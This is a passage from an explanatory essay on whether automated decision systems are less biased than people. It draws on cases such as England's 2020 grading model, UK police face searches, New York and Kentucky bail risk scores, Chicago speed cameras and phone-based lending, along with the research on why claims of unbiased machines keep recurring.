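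In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang conceded that treating convictions as the truth had been a "serious oversight". They admitted that they could not match the men by social class, and said they expected the model to do worse if they could. But they insisted that "machine learning is neutral" and that software trained on unbiased labels would be more objective than a person. That may be true, but they had no unbiased labels. Stinson calls the study negligent because plenty of evidence already showed that police and courts treat people unequally.

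Data can also mislead by leaving people out. Stinson describes Street Bump, an app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them so that a city could repair its roads. Residents of wealthier neighbourhoods were more likely to own smartphones, so the app collected more reports from their streets.

### A school's past and a pupil's grade

Even with sound data, someone must decide which facts should count in an individual case. When England cancelled its school-leaving exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to award grades. Teachers ranked their pupils in each subject. The model calculated how many of each grade a school should get, largely from its results in the previous three years, and assigned them in order of rank. A brilliant pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade had little chance of getting one.

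Ofqual included the school's record because the grades teachers expected, which they also submitted, were much higher overall than in earlier years. But the method did not work for very small classes, which were more common at private schools, so the model relied on the teachers' grades there instead. Stinson notes that the model tended to lower the grades teachers had assigned at state schools and was more likely to raise those at private schools. After several days of protest, the government abandoned the model's grades.

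Leaving out an input is a choice too. The hospital software did not use race, but leaving race out could not correct a label that already reflected unequal care.

### Police face searches

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million photographs of people they have detained. Software scores how similar the faces are and returns those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more correct matches but also more false ones.

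The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested this software for the government. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), more than 99% of searches at the setting police used would return the right person's photograph if it was in the database. The Home Office acknowledged that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results.

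The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, reproduces the laboratory's figures for a lower threshold. When the person was not in the database being searched, the search still returned a match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, or about four and 99 false leads per 1,000 such searches.

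Wilding and Boffey found in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the problem since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by raising the threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the higher threshold lasted only a month.

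Some of the lost leads would have pointed to the right person and others to the wrong one, and the fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many of each there were. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but the number of innocent people officers had questioned was unknown. By then the Home Office had bought a replacement that, in tests, could run at settings with no significant differences between groups. A better algorithm can make this trade-off less severe, but someone still has to set its threshold.

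### How much evidence is enough?

Testing could show the police how many wrong leads come with each right one, but not how many they should accept. The philosopher Richard Rudner made a general version of this point in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, but evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. They have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, Rudner argued that people should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. The reason is moral, so accepting a hypothesis involves a moral judgement. Phillips-Brown models the argument about search engines on Rudner's, with relevance in place of truth.

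For a machine that flags people, the costs of the two kinds of mistake determine where the threshold should be. Let *p* be the probability that a person has the condition the machine is looking for. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, or miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the person is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Not flagging them has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

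(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), so the rule is to flag when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. A patient with a 30% chance of having a disease would go home under the first threshold and have more tests under the second, although the model and its prediction are the same.

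The rule also works in reverse. Anyone who flags people only when the probability is above 0.9 is treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss, whether or not they have thought about it. The rule assumes that the probabilities are reliable. The police software's scores measure how alike two faces are, not how likely they are to belong to the same person, so the police can't calculate a threshold just from how bad each error is. The rule also adds the two harms together as if the same person suffered both, but in a police search an innocent stranger suffers from the false alarm and a victim of crime may suffer from the miss.

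In a 1956 reply to Rudner, Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because their job is to assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do. A forecaster can announce a 30% chance of rain without knowing whether the listener is a farmer with hay to dry or a commuter choosing a coat. This is a good way to handle the threshold when possible, because it leaves the decision to someone who knows the consequences and can answer for it.

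Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who states a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%. Jeffrey did not think that holding a degree of belief meant accepting a hypothesis in this sense. Even if Jeffrey was right, reporting probabilities removes only the choice of threshold. The hospital software would have ranked patients in the same order without a cut-off, because it was trained to predict cost. Some users also need a decision rather than a probability. An umpire has to call a ball or a strike even when the probability of a strike is 53%, and a police officer can't look through 19 million faces ranked by similarity, so the list needs a cut-off.

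### Reading the result

Someone has to interpret a machine's result, and Wu and Zhang accused journalists of misinterpreting theirs. As an example, they calculated the chance that Wu himself would break the law if their software flagged him. They assumed that it flagged 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and that 0.36% of people were criminals. The chance was then only 4.39%, because criminals are so rare that most people flagged would be innocent, as are most people who fail a polygraph screening.

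People can suffer badly when police trust a face recognition match too much. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a Tennessee grandmother who spent nearly six months in jail because of a face recognition result before police released her.

Organisations usually promise that a trained person will check the machine's output. Obermeyer and colleagues measured how much such checking achieved. The hospital gave doctors information from the records of patients who scored above the 55th percentile but below the cut-off for automatic selection, and asked them to consider these patients for the programme. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Choosing those with the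 most predicted illness at each score would have produced 26.9%. Eligibility rules and other practical matters also affected who joined, so the doctors were not responsible for the whole shortfall, but their review did little to correct the software.

### Choosing when to use the machine

The people who use a machine choose whom it can misjudge. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that about 80% of the chain's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with the software were in other areas. Staff confronted customers after false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists notes that false positives were also more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Even with equal error rates, those communities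 would have faced more false accusations, because the company had put more of the cameras there. Regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

In baseball, the players decide when to use the machine. MLB could have let the cameras call every pitch, but players strongly preferred appeals. Each team starts a game with two and loses one whenever an appeal fails. Blum (2026), in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, reports that the system overturned just over half of the calls that players challenged in its first season. Players challenge the calls they think are mistaken, so umpires' overall error rate can't be inferred from this figure, but the players often misjudged the pitch too. Catchers were much more successful than batters, and some teams used their appeals far better than others. By one estimate, Cincinnati gained 16.8 runs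 over the season and Cleveland lost 13.4, though the same cameras and zone applied to both.

### Tests for each choice

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to its source because they had the software's inputs, its scores, its label and the patients' later health. They point out that outside researchers rarely have all of these and often have to guess why a system treats groups differently. Regulators can lack information too. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned about the bias in the police software only in late 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

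Different tests reveal different human choices. Investigators at St George's could read the penalty for a foreign name in the program itself. Reading the hospital software's code would not have shown that Black patients were sicker than their scores implied, so researchers had to compare the scores with medical records. Neither method would have exposed the fingerprint examiners' changes of mind, which Dror and colleagues found by giving them prints they had judged before.

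| Where judgement enters | Test | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | A second instrument | Judge the same pitches with a differently defined zone and count the calls that change |
| Label | Known answers | Compare scores with what users care about, such as illness instead of cost |
| Data | Known answers | Try the model on new photographs of both groups from a single source |
| Inputs | Access to the code | See which facts count, then change one and run the case again |
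| Threshold | Error rates by group | Count false alarms and misses in each group at several thresholds |
| Reading of the output | Blind repetition | Give the same output to another reader who knows nothing else about the case |
| When to use the machine | Error rates by group | Count false alarms among everyone in each group, including people the machine never checks |

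## When are machines less biased than the people they replace?

Tests can show that a machine is biased without showing that a person would do better. If St George's had scrapped its program, the applications would have gone back to the selectors whose prejudices it had learned. To find out whether a machine improves on people, someone has to compare both sets of decisions on the same cases, or at least similar ones.

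Psychologists began comparing expert judgment with formulas long before modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl described two ways to make a prediction from facts about a person. An expert can study the facts, perhaps interview the person, and form an opinion, or a clerk can put the facts into a formula. Meehl found about 20 studies in which experts and formulas had predicted the same thing, such as success in training or recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

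Burgess's parole research provided an early comparison, because three prison psychiatrists had also made predictions about the men. The psychiatrists were slightly better than his table at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the table scored every man.

In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published an analysis combining 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In about half, the two were similarly accurate. Even more experienced experts were less accurate than formulas on average, and experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview. However, these studies measured accuracy, not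 how mistakes were distributed across different groups of people.

### Why a crude formula can beat an expert

A formula gives the same facts the same weight every time. Suppose a psychologist rates patients' chances of recovery. Each rating reflects a stable view of the facts in the file, plus passing influences such as tiredness or the previous patient. If the passing influences account for 36% of the variation in the ratings and have nothing to do with recovery, then

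correlation of ratings with recovery = √(1 − 0.36) × correlation of stable view with recovery

Correlation here runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The square root is 0.8, so if the stable view has a correlation of 0.5 with recovery, the actual ratings have a correlation of only 0.4. A formula that copied the stable view would reach 0.5 using only information the psychologist already had.

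In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built formulas to imitate 29 clinicians who had diagnosed 861 patients from a personality test. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. But a formula built this way will also copy any prejudice the person applies consistently, as the program at St George's did.

*Psychological AI* describes a method for predicting whether defendants will miss a court date. The method selects a few useful facts, estimates their weights and rounds them. Although rounding discards information, the rounded weights can predict new cases better because exact weights partly reflect accidents in the sample. Using more facts does not guarantee more accurate predictions. COMPAS uses more than 130 variables and predicts no more accurately than online workers with little or no experience of the task.

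Meehl accepted that experts should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and he has just broken his leg, a sensible person ignores the formula. But experts may find such exceptions too often, and overrule the formula for reasons that have no bearing on the outcome.

### Bail decisions in New York City

The best-known modern comparison concerns judges who decide whether to jail people before trial. In New York City, judges base this decision on whether the defendant would fail to appear in court if released (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*), so prediction is a large part of the job.

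Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on the city's records from 2008 to 2013. It used defendants' ages, current charges and criminal records, but not their race. The judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court.

The researchers could not check the algorithm's predictions for everyone, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. They got around part of this problem because courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. The two judges should have similar defendants, and the outcomes of the lenient judge's 80 are known. The algorithm picks the ten riskiest of those 80 to jail, which leaves 70. If fewer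 of these 70 miss court than of the strict judge's 70, the algorithm has chosen better whom to jail, as it did in the study.

This method cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jailed. To estimate this, the researchers assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, and then tried less favourable assumptions. The first assumption could be wrong because a judge may have noticed something that no record contains, such as a defendant threatening a witness.

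In the researchers' simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. (The main analysis counted failure to appear as the crime, though the researchers also found reductions in other categories, including violent crime.)

The effect on racial disparities depended on what the researchers told the algorithm to do. When it ranked defendants purely by risk, Black and Hispanic people made up a slightly larger share of those jailed than under the judges. When the researchers required equal release rates for all races, that share was well below the judges', and the algorithm was accurate enough that crime still fell by about 23%.

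In a simulation, a judge's priorities may also look like errors. Rambachan tested for this in a later paper by looking for decisions that no consistent set of priorities could explain. He estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make "systematic prediction mistakes", according to Courthouse News. Many of the other judges may predict well.

### Can you ask the same question twice?

Machines are also easier than people to test for prejudice. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the bail researchers, argued in a 2019 New York Times essay that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. He drew on an experiment in which he and Marianne Bertrand sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than similar ones with typically Black names.

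The experiment took months and could show discrimination only on average, because an employer might have rejected any single CV for another reason. A manager can't forget a CV and judge it afresh under a different name. With a hiring program, an investigator can change only the name and compare the two scores in seconds. If the name affects the score, the company can remove it from the CVs the program reads, whereas training a manager to ignore names may not work.

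But the test requires the company to give the investigator access, and it shows only the effect of the input the investigator changes. The hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs would have passed a test that changed the patient's race, because it never used race and its bias came from the label it was trained to predict.

Software trained on a better label can even expose a bias in expert practice. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues used knee X-rays to study why Black patients reported more pain than other patients whose knees doctors had graded as equally damaged. The standard grades explained 9% of the difference in pain. A model trained to predict the pain patients reported explained 43%, because it used signs in the X-rays that the grades left out. If the researchers had used the doctors' grades as the label, the model would have learned to miss those signs too.

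### Speed cameras and police stops in Chicago

Traffic enforcement offers a comparison of machines and police outside the laboratory. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* compares speed camera tickets and police stops in Chicago with estimates of who drives on the city's roads. Xu, Smart and colleagues based these estimates on mobile phone location data covering about 46 million trips.

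On roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers accounted for about 54% of camera tickets but about 70% of police stops. On roads where half the drivers were white, white drivers accounted for about half of camera tickets but less than 20% of police stops. Levinson (2024), one of the researchers, wrote in *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* that cameras "don't have racial bias".

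The gap is large, but speed cameras ticket only speeding, while more than half of Chicago's police stops in 2023 concerned licence plates, registration or equipment rather than moving violations. University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* also explains that police reports record the driver's race, but for camera tickets the researchers estimated race from the census tract where each ticket was sent. If every ticket went to a tract where half the residents were Black, this method would count half the tickets as going to Black drivers, even if every ticketed driver were Black. The error is smaller where neighbourhoods are more segregated.

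*Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* compares police speeding stops with measured speeding in ten American cities, because a driver's presence on a road doesn't show how fast they were going. On average, police made somewhat more stops in areas with more non-white residents than driving behaviour there would explain. The pattern was strong in Mesa, Arizona, but reversed in Houston. A speed camera's advantage over the police may therefore depend on which force it replaces.

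Other evidence from Chicago counts against the cameras. ProPublica found that between 2015 and 2019, households in the city's majority-Black postcodes received about four camera tickets each, including red-light tickets, while those in majority-white postcodes received fewer than two. The city had spread its cameras roughly evenly among neighbourhoods, but the roads differed. One speed camera stood beside a steel plant on a busy four-lane road in a majority-Black area. Another stood on a two-lane street in a whiter, richer area, where drivers had to steer around a pedestrian island. Both roads had a limit of 30 miles an hour, but in 2020 the first camera issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 miles an hour over it, and the second issued five.

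Both sets of findings can be true, because a camera may treat everyone who drives past it alike while the city's road design exposes some neighbourhoods to many more fines. Nebiyou Tilahun, a planning researcher in Chicago, worked on the comparison with police and on an earlier study that found unequal ticketing. The earlier study also found that speed cameras reduced the expected number of fatal and severe crashes by 15%. Black Chicagoans die in crashes at twice the rate of white residents, so removing the cameras could hurt the neighbourhoods that pay the most fines. Narrowing the roads would reduce both fines and crashes.

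### Do people judge machines too harshly?

The law professor Andrew Keane Woods, in *Robophobia*, argues that people often reject a machine for having faults when they should ask whether it has fewer faults than the alternative. Patients in several studies preferred a human doctor even after researchers told them the machine was more effective. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the governor stopped the company's tests there. Crashes involving human drivers killed 1,010 people in the state that year, and the governor announced no comparable change. Woods thinks people die as a result of this attitude, because the more dangerous option stays in use.

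The principle is sound, but it needs a fair comparison. Woods cites Tesla's report of one accident for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous features on, nearly seven times the distance per accident for American cars generally (492,000 miles). However, people tend to use such features on motorways, where crashes are rarer, and Teslas are newer than the average car. Learning whether the software drives better than people would require comparing them in similar cars on the same roads.

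Preferring people to machines is not always a mistake either. Woods acknowledges that some patients may be better off with a human doctor who makes them feel respected, and that bad algorithms can worsen discrimination. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that machines make a different kind of decision from people, because they favour facts that are easy to count and leave out emotion and moral judgement. On this view, a lower error rate is weaker evidence for the machine than it seems, since it counts only the mistakes that somebody has defined and recorded. This objection is weaker for a question like whether a defendant came to court than for what punishment someone deserves.

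### What happened in Kentucky

In the New York simulation, the algorithm made the decisions, but American courts usually give the score to a judge, who can ignore it. Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, and the law professor Megan Stevenson studied the results in more than a million criminal cases.

In the following months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared because judges were "going back to their prior ways", as Stevenson put it. The share of defendants released, whether or not they posted bail, had risen only slightly. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also increased. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different trends in different parts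 of the state.

The scores' predictions may not have caused even the initial change. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that Kentucky's judges already had the scores before June 2011. They then began receiving a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges chose not to require it about 50% more often, though they had no new information about risk. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges' reputations, because a judge who had followed it could share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime.

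Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. This can create a gap even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 low-risk defendants and at first release 30% of them without bail. After the recommendation, the first judge releases 50% and the second, who sees more Black defendants, releases 35%.

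| | White defendants | Black defendants | Released without bail, after the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 900 | 100 | 50% |
| Second judge | 500 | 500 | 35% |
| Both judges | 1,400 | 600 | 45% of white and 38% of Black defendants |

A racial gap of about seven percentage points has appeared where there was none before. Everyone is scored the same way, but a defendant's chance of benefiting from the score depends on the judge.

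Judges also have aims that a risk score leaves out. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the effects of risk scores depend heavily on how judges use them. They found that judges in Virginia, who see the scores when sentencing, often gave young defendants lighter sentences than the scores suggested. Young people reoffend more, but judges have long considered them less to blame. A researcher who looked only at reoffending would count this leniency as a mistake, and some of the apparent gains in bail simulations may come from counting similar decisions as mistakes.

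### Do people correct the machine's mistakes?

Overruling a score would be useful if judges did it mainly in broken-leg cases, where they know a decisive fact that the score leaves out. Economists have tested this for bail by comparing judges with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, so that a judge does not look worse merely for being lenient. About 90% of judges who overrode the algorithm did worse than it would have. The other 10% did better and seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

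More recent evidence is less favourable to the scores. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2025 on a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk score and a recommendation in only some cases. The recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and following the score alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. The score used only nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record, while the New York algorithm had learned from a very large number of local cases. In a commentary on this work, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour notes that the missing-outcomes problem remains central because the data come from the decisions that people hope to improve.

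Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, found that American judges used risk scores selectively in pretrial hearings. Judges could use a score to get through routine cases quickly or to defend a decision they already wanted to make. They could set a score aside when they thought it understated the seriousness of an offence.

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to review the output. Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology, examined 41 such policies in a 2022 paper. He argued that people generally cannot do what these policies ask, because they follow bad advice and overrule good advice. In experiments that Green ran with Yiling Chen, people who received a risk score made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and they responded to the score differently for Black and white defendants.

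Green thinks requiring human review can do harm, because it reassures the public about a faulty system and leaves the reviewer to take the blame. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the task before adopting it, and to show by experiment that any reviewers can catch its errors. Some reviewers probably can, since 10% of judges improved on the bail algorithm, but an agency would have to find out which ones.

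### Less biased is not free of bias

The evidence that machines are less biased than people is strongest for consistency. Formulas also tend to predict better than people when there are many past cases, conditions have not changed much, and the outcome they are trained to predict is close to the one users care about. The evidence on race is narrower. Any advantage there depends on whom the machine replaces and what its designers program it to do, and it can disappear if officials follow the output in some places but not others.

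A machine can meet all these conditions and still be biased. Suppose judges jail 30% of the Black defendants who would have come to court and 15% of the white ones, while an algorithm would jail 20% and 14%. The algorithm would wrongly jail fewer people in both groups and narrow the gap between them, but it would still wrongly jail Black defendants more often. In New York City, economists found that an algorithm trained without data on race or ethnicity recommended releasing Black defendants less often than white defendants who were equally likely to stay out of trouble.

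## Why do claims of unbiased machines keep returning?

A company selling a scoring program can often truthfully say that the program is less biased than the people it would replace. Many sellers and officials go further and say that the program has no bias, although others made the same claim about photographs, parole tables and fingerprints. There are at least five explanations for why this claim keeps returning. Distrusted officials need to look fair, sellers profit from the claim, and people can avoid some blame by using a machine. People may also expect machines to be impartial, and the human bias that the machines are supposed to correct is real.

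### Officials under suspicion

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that governments came to rely on numbers mostly under pressure from suspicious outsiders. An unelected official can always be accused of favouring friends, while a decision made by a fixed rule "has at least the appearance of being fair and impersonal". Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". The usual explanation had been that numbers served physics so well that everyone else copied them.

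One of Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbours. In 1936 Congress declared that the federal government should help pay for flood defences if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the costs. The Corps had strong opponents. Railway companies did not want to compete with subsidised waterways, and power companies did not want public dams. The Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation works in the western states, wanted some of the same rivers. In his account, cost-benefit analysis grew into a detailed set of uniform rules because the agencies had to defend their figures against hostile experts.

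The rules did not make the agencies impartial. Around 1940 the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, and each agency's analysis favoured its own claim. If the dam's main benefit was flood control, the Corps had the better claim and local farmers would pay little. If its main benefit was irrigation, the Bureau had the better claim, farmers would have to repay much of the cost, and no landowner could get subsidised water for more than 160 acres. The large landowners preferred the Corps, which eventually built the dam.

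The results of such calculations can depend on the analyst's judgment, even though they look like arithmetic. Suppose a dam costs $20 million and prevents $1 million of flood damage a year for 50 years. Benefits that arrive later count for less, and the analyst chooses an interest rate to set how much less. At 3%, the benefits are worth $25.7 million today and the dam passes, but at 5% they are worth $18.3 million and it fails.

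Porter's best evidence is that secure professions resisted fixed rules even when they were very good at mathematics. Victorian actuaries fought government attempts to standardise their accounts because they thought their work needed expert discretion. French state engineers calculated costs and benefits, but they belonged to a respected elite and had less need to prove they had followed a rule.

The thesis works less well outside government. Galton held no office and faced no suspicion of favouritism when he praised the "mechanical precision" of his composites. The thesis also explains why an official would want a rule, but not why the public should believe the rule is fair.

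### Lenders who read phones

Sellers have a simpler motive. Smith (2025) interviewed 25 executives, investors and data scientists for *The Gendered Algorithm* between August 2023 and February 2024. Their companies make small loans in low- and middle-income countries, often to people with no credit history, and use data from applicants' phones to predict who will repay.

Some of these companies start by lending small sums more or less at random, then use software to find what distinguishes the phones of people who repaid. One interviewee said that customers with more than 12 finance apps were over twice as risky as those with fewer than five, and that people who took a lot of selfies tended to be worse at repaying. The company did not try to explain such patterns in human terms.

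The interviewees thought this made lending fair. An executive in East Africa said that machine learning "removes any bias because there's no human being" reading the applicant's messages. A company founder in India said, "data is the truth. Data will never lie." Another executive recalled that the promise of lending without prejudice had also helped attract a venture capital investor. Sellers have a further reason to claim their AI is unbiased where governments demand neutral AI from suppliers.

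The companies left gender out of their models, but several interviewees accepted that a model could infer it from income or type of employment. At two companies in India, women made up between 20% and 30% of borrowers. The share was about 35% at one in Kenya and close to half at companies operating in Mexico and the Philippines. Women also tended to get smaller loans, though the interviewees did not make clear whether the companies offered less or the women asked for less. Yet interviewees agreed that women were better at repaying.

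Smith regards this as a sign of market inefficiency and possible discrimination, but the repayment gap alone cannot show that women faced a higher threshold. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If half the approved women have an 85% chance and half a 95% chance, 90% of the women will repay. If every approved man has an 85% chance, 85% of the men will. Women repay more often even though both groups faced the same threshold. To test for a higher threshold, a researcher would need to compare men and women who had only just qualified, but the companies gave Smith no raw data on borrowers or loan sizes.

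A lender interested only in profit should have looked into this quickly, since it might have been turning away good customers. One interviewee said that nobody had raised the question at his company, and another said that they had no time to track such effects. Most interviewees seem to have believed their own claims. They had gone into business hoping to reach people banks ignored. However, Smith invited more than 160 people, and the 25 who agreed to talk may have been unusually proud of their work. Commerce gives people a reason to repeat the claim and little reason to check it, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Geoffrey Franglen had nothing to sell when he wrote the admissions program at St George's.

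### Who gets the blame?

A company may also face less outrage over a biased machine than over a biased employee. The psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues tested this in eight experiments, published in 2023 as *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*. Participants read about a company whose hiring had discriminated against women. Some read that a person was responsible for the decisions, and others that an algorithm was.

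Participants were less outraged when the algorithm discriminated than when a manager did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The researchers attributed the difference to motive, since people readily suspect a manager who rejects women of disliking women but do not think a program dislikes anybody. That belief about the program is reasonable, but it is a poor reason to excuse the company, which chose the program and could have tested it.

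In the experiments, companies also received less praise when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when their employees did. An executive would therefore do better to buy the software if they fear a scandal, but to leave the credit with the staff if they expect the new system to work well.

These experiments measured the reactions of onlookers, so they do not show that anyone adopts a machine to escape blame. Albright's study of Kentucky bail comes closer to showing this, because judges became more lenient once they had an official recommendation to point to. Real victims may also be angrier than people reading about an invented company, as the protests over English pupils' grades in 2020 suggest.

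### Trust before the first mistake

All this works largely because people already find it plausible that machines are impartial. In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (2021), Andrea Bonezzi and Massimiliano Ostinelli found that people were less likely to see bias in a decision that produced a racial or gender disparity if an algorithm had made it. Participants, including members of the groups that stood to lose, assumed that an algorithm treats everyone equally because it applies its rules without regard to whom it is judging. In effect, they took consistency as evidence of fairness, but a rule can be applied consistently and still be unfair, as with the lending rule that refuses one postcode.

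Research on whether people follow a machine's advice gives conflicting results. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported experiments in which people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise it. In one, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph. All received the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Those who believed it came from an algorithm moved an average of 45% of the way from their own guess to the advice, compared with 30% for the others. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

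Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had found the opposite tendency in 2015. Their participants could win money by betting on forecasts from a statistical model or from a person, for example about how well business students had done in their courses. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the person. They forgave a person's mistakes more easily than a model's.

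The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Logg's participants decided how far to trust the algorithm without having seen it fail. People may start with high expectations of a machine and then abandon it too quickly when it errs. That could help explain why the claim returns, because a new machine has no record of mistakes.

However, in 13 studies published in 2023, Chiara Longoni and colleagues told people about a mistake in a public service and asked what they expected from a similar system or official. People generalised from one algorithm to another more than from one official to another, because they thought algorithms were much alike. People might therefore distrust a new risk score because an earlier one failed. A seller can avoid this by presenting the product as a different kind of system, as the lenders did when they contrasted machine learning with loan officers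 and paper forms.

### What each new machine does remove

When sellers contrast a machine with biased human judges, the contrast is often accurate. Loan officers have discriminated, artists "improved" the specimens they drew, and Illinois officials sold parole. A lender that never sees its applicants cannot judge them by their clothes. Each new instrument removes a form of bias that people could see and had complained about, and its designers may sincerely feel they have learned from the past.

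People mistakenly conclude that removing one source of bias leaves none. Criticism of the last instrument can encourage this mistake by showing designers what to remove. Lenders once discounted wives' earnings, so the phone-lending companies made a point of not asking about gender. But this precaution makes other discrimination harder to detect, because a company that does not record gender will struggle to check whether women get smaller loans than men with the same finances.

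This explanation accounts for the sincerity of people like Smith's interviewees and for the good results that machines sometimes achieve. It does not show why people so often claim perfection when they could truthfully claim improvement. The needs of officials and sellers, and the public's expectations, seem more important there.

### Albania's virtual minister

All five explanations bear on a promise that the Albanian government made in September 2025. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and faces pressure to reduce corruption. In January 2025 the government launched Diella, a chatbot that helps people use the state's online services. Diella had recorded 972,000 interactions by September, according to the Albanian Government Council of Ministers. Prime Minister Edi Rama then announced that Diella would join his cabinet and oversee public tenders, in which companies compete for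 government contracts. He promised that the tenders would be "100% free of corruption", according to AP News' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025). Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) adds that Rama described Diella as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism.

A month later the government had still not explained what data Diella was trained on or who supervised it. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called Diella "just a chatbot" in DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

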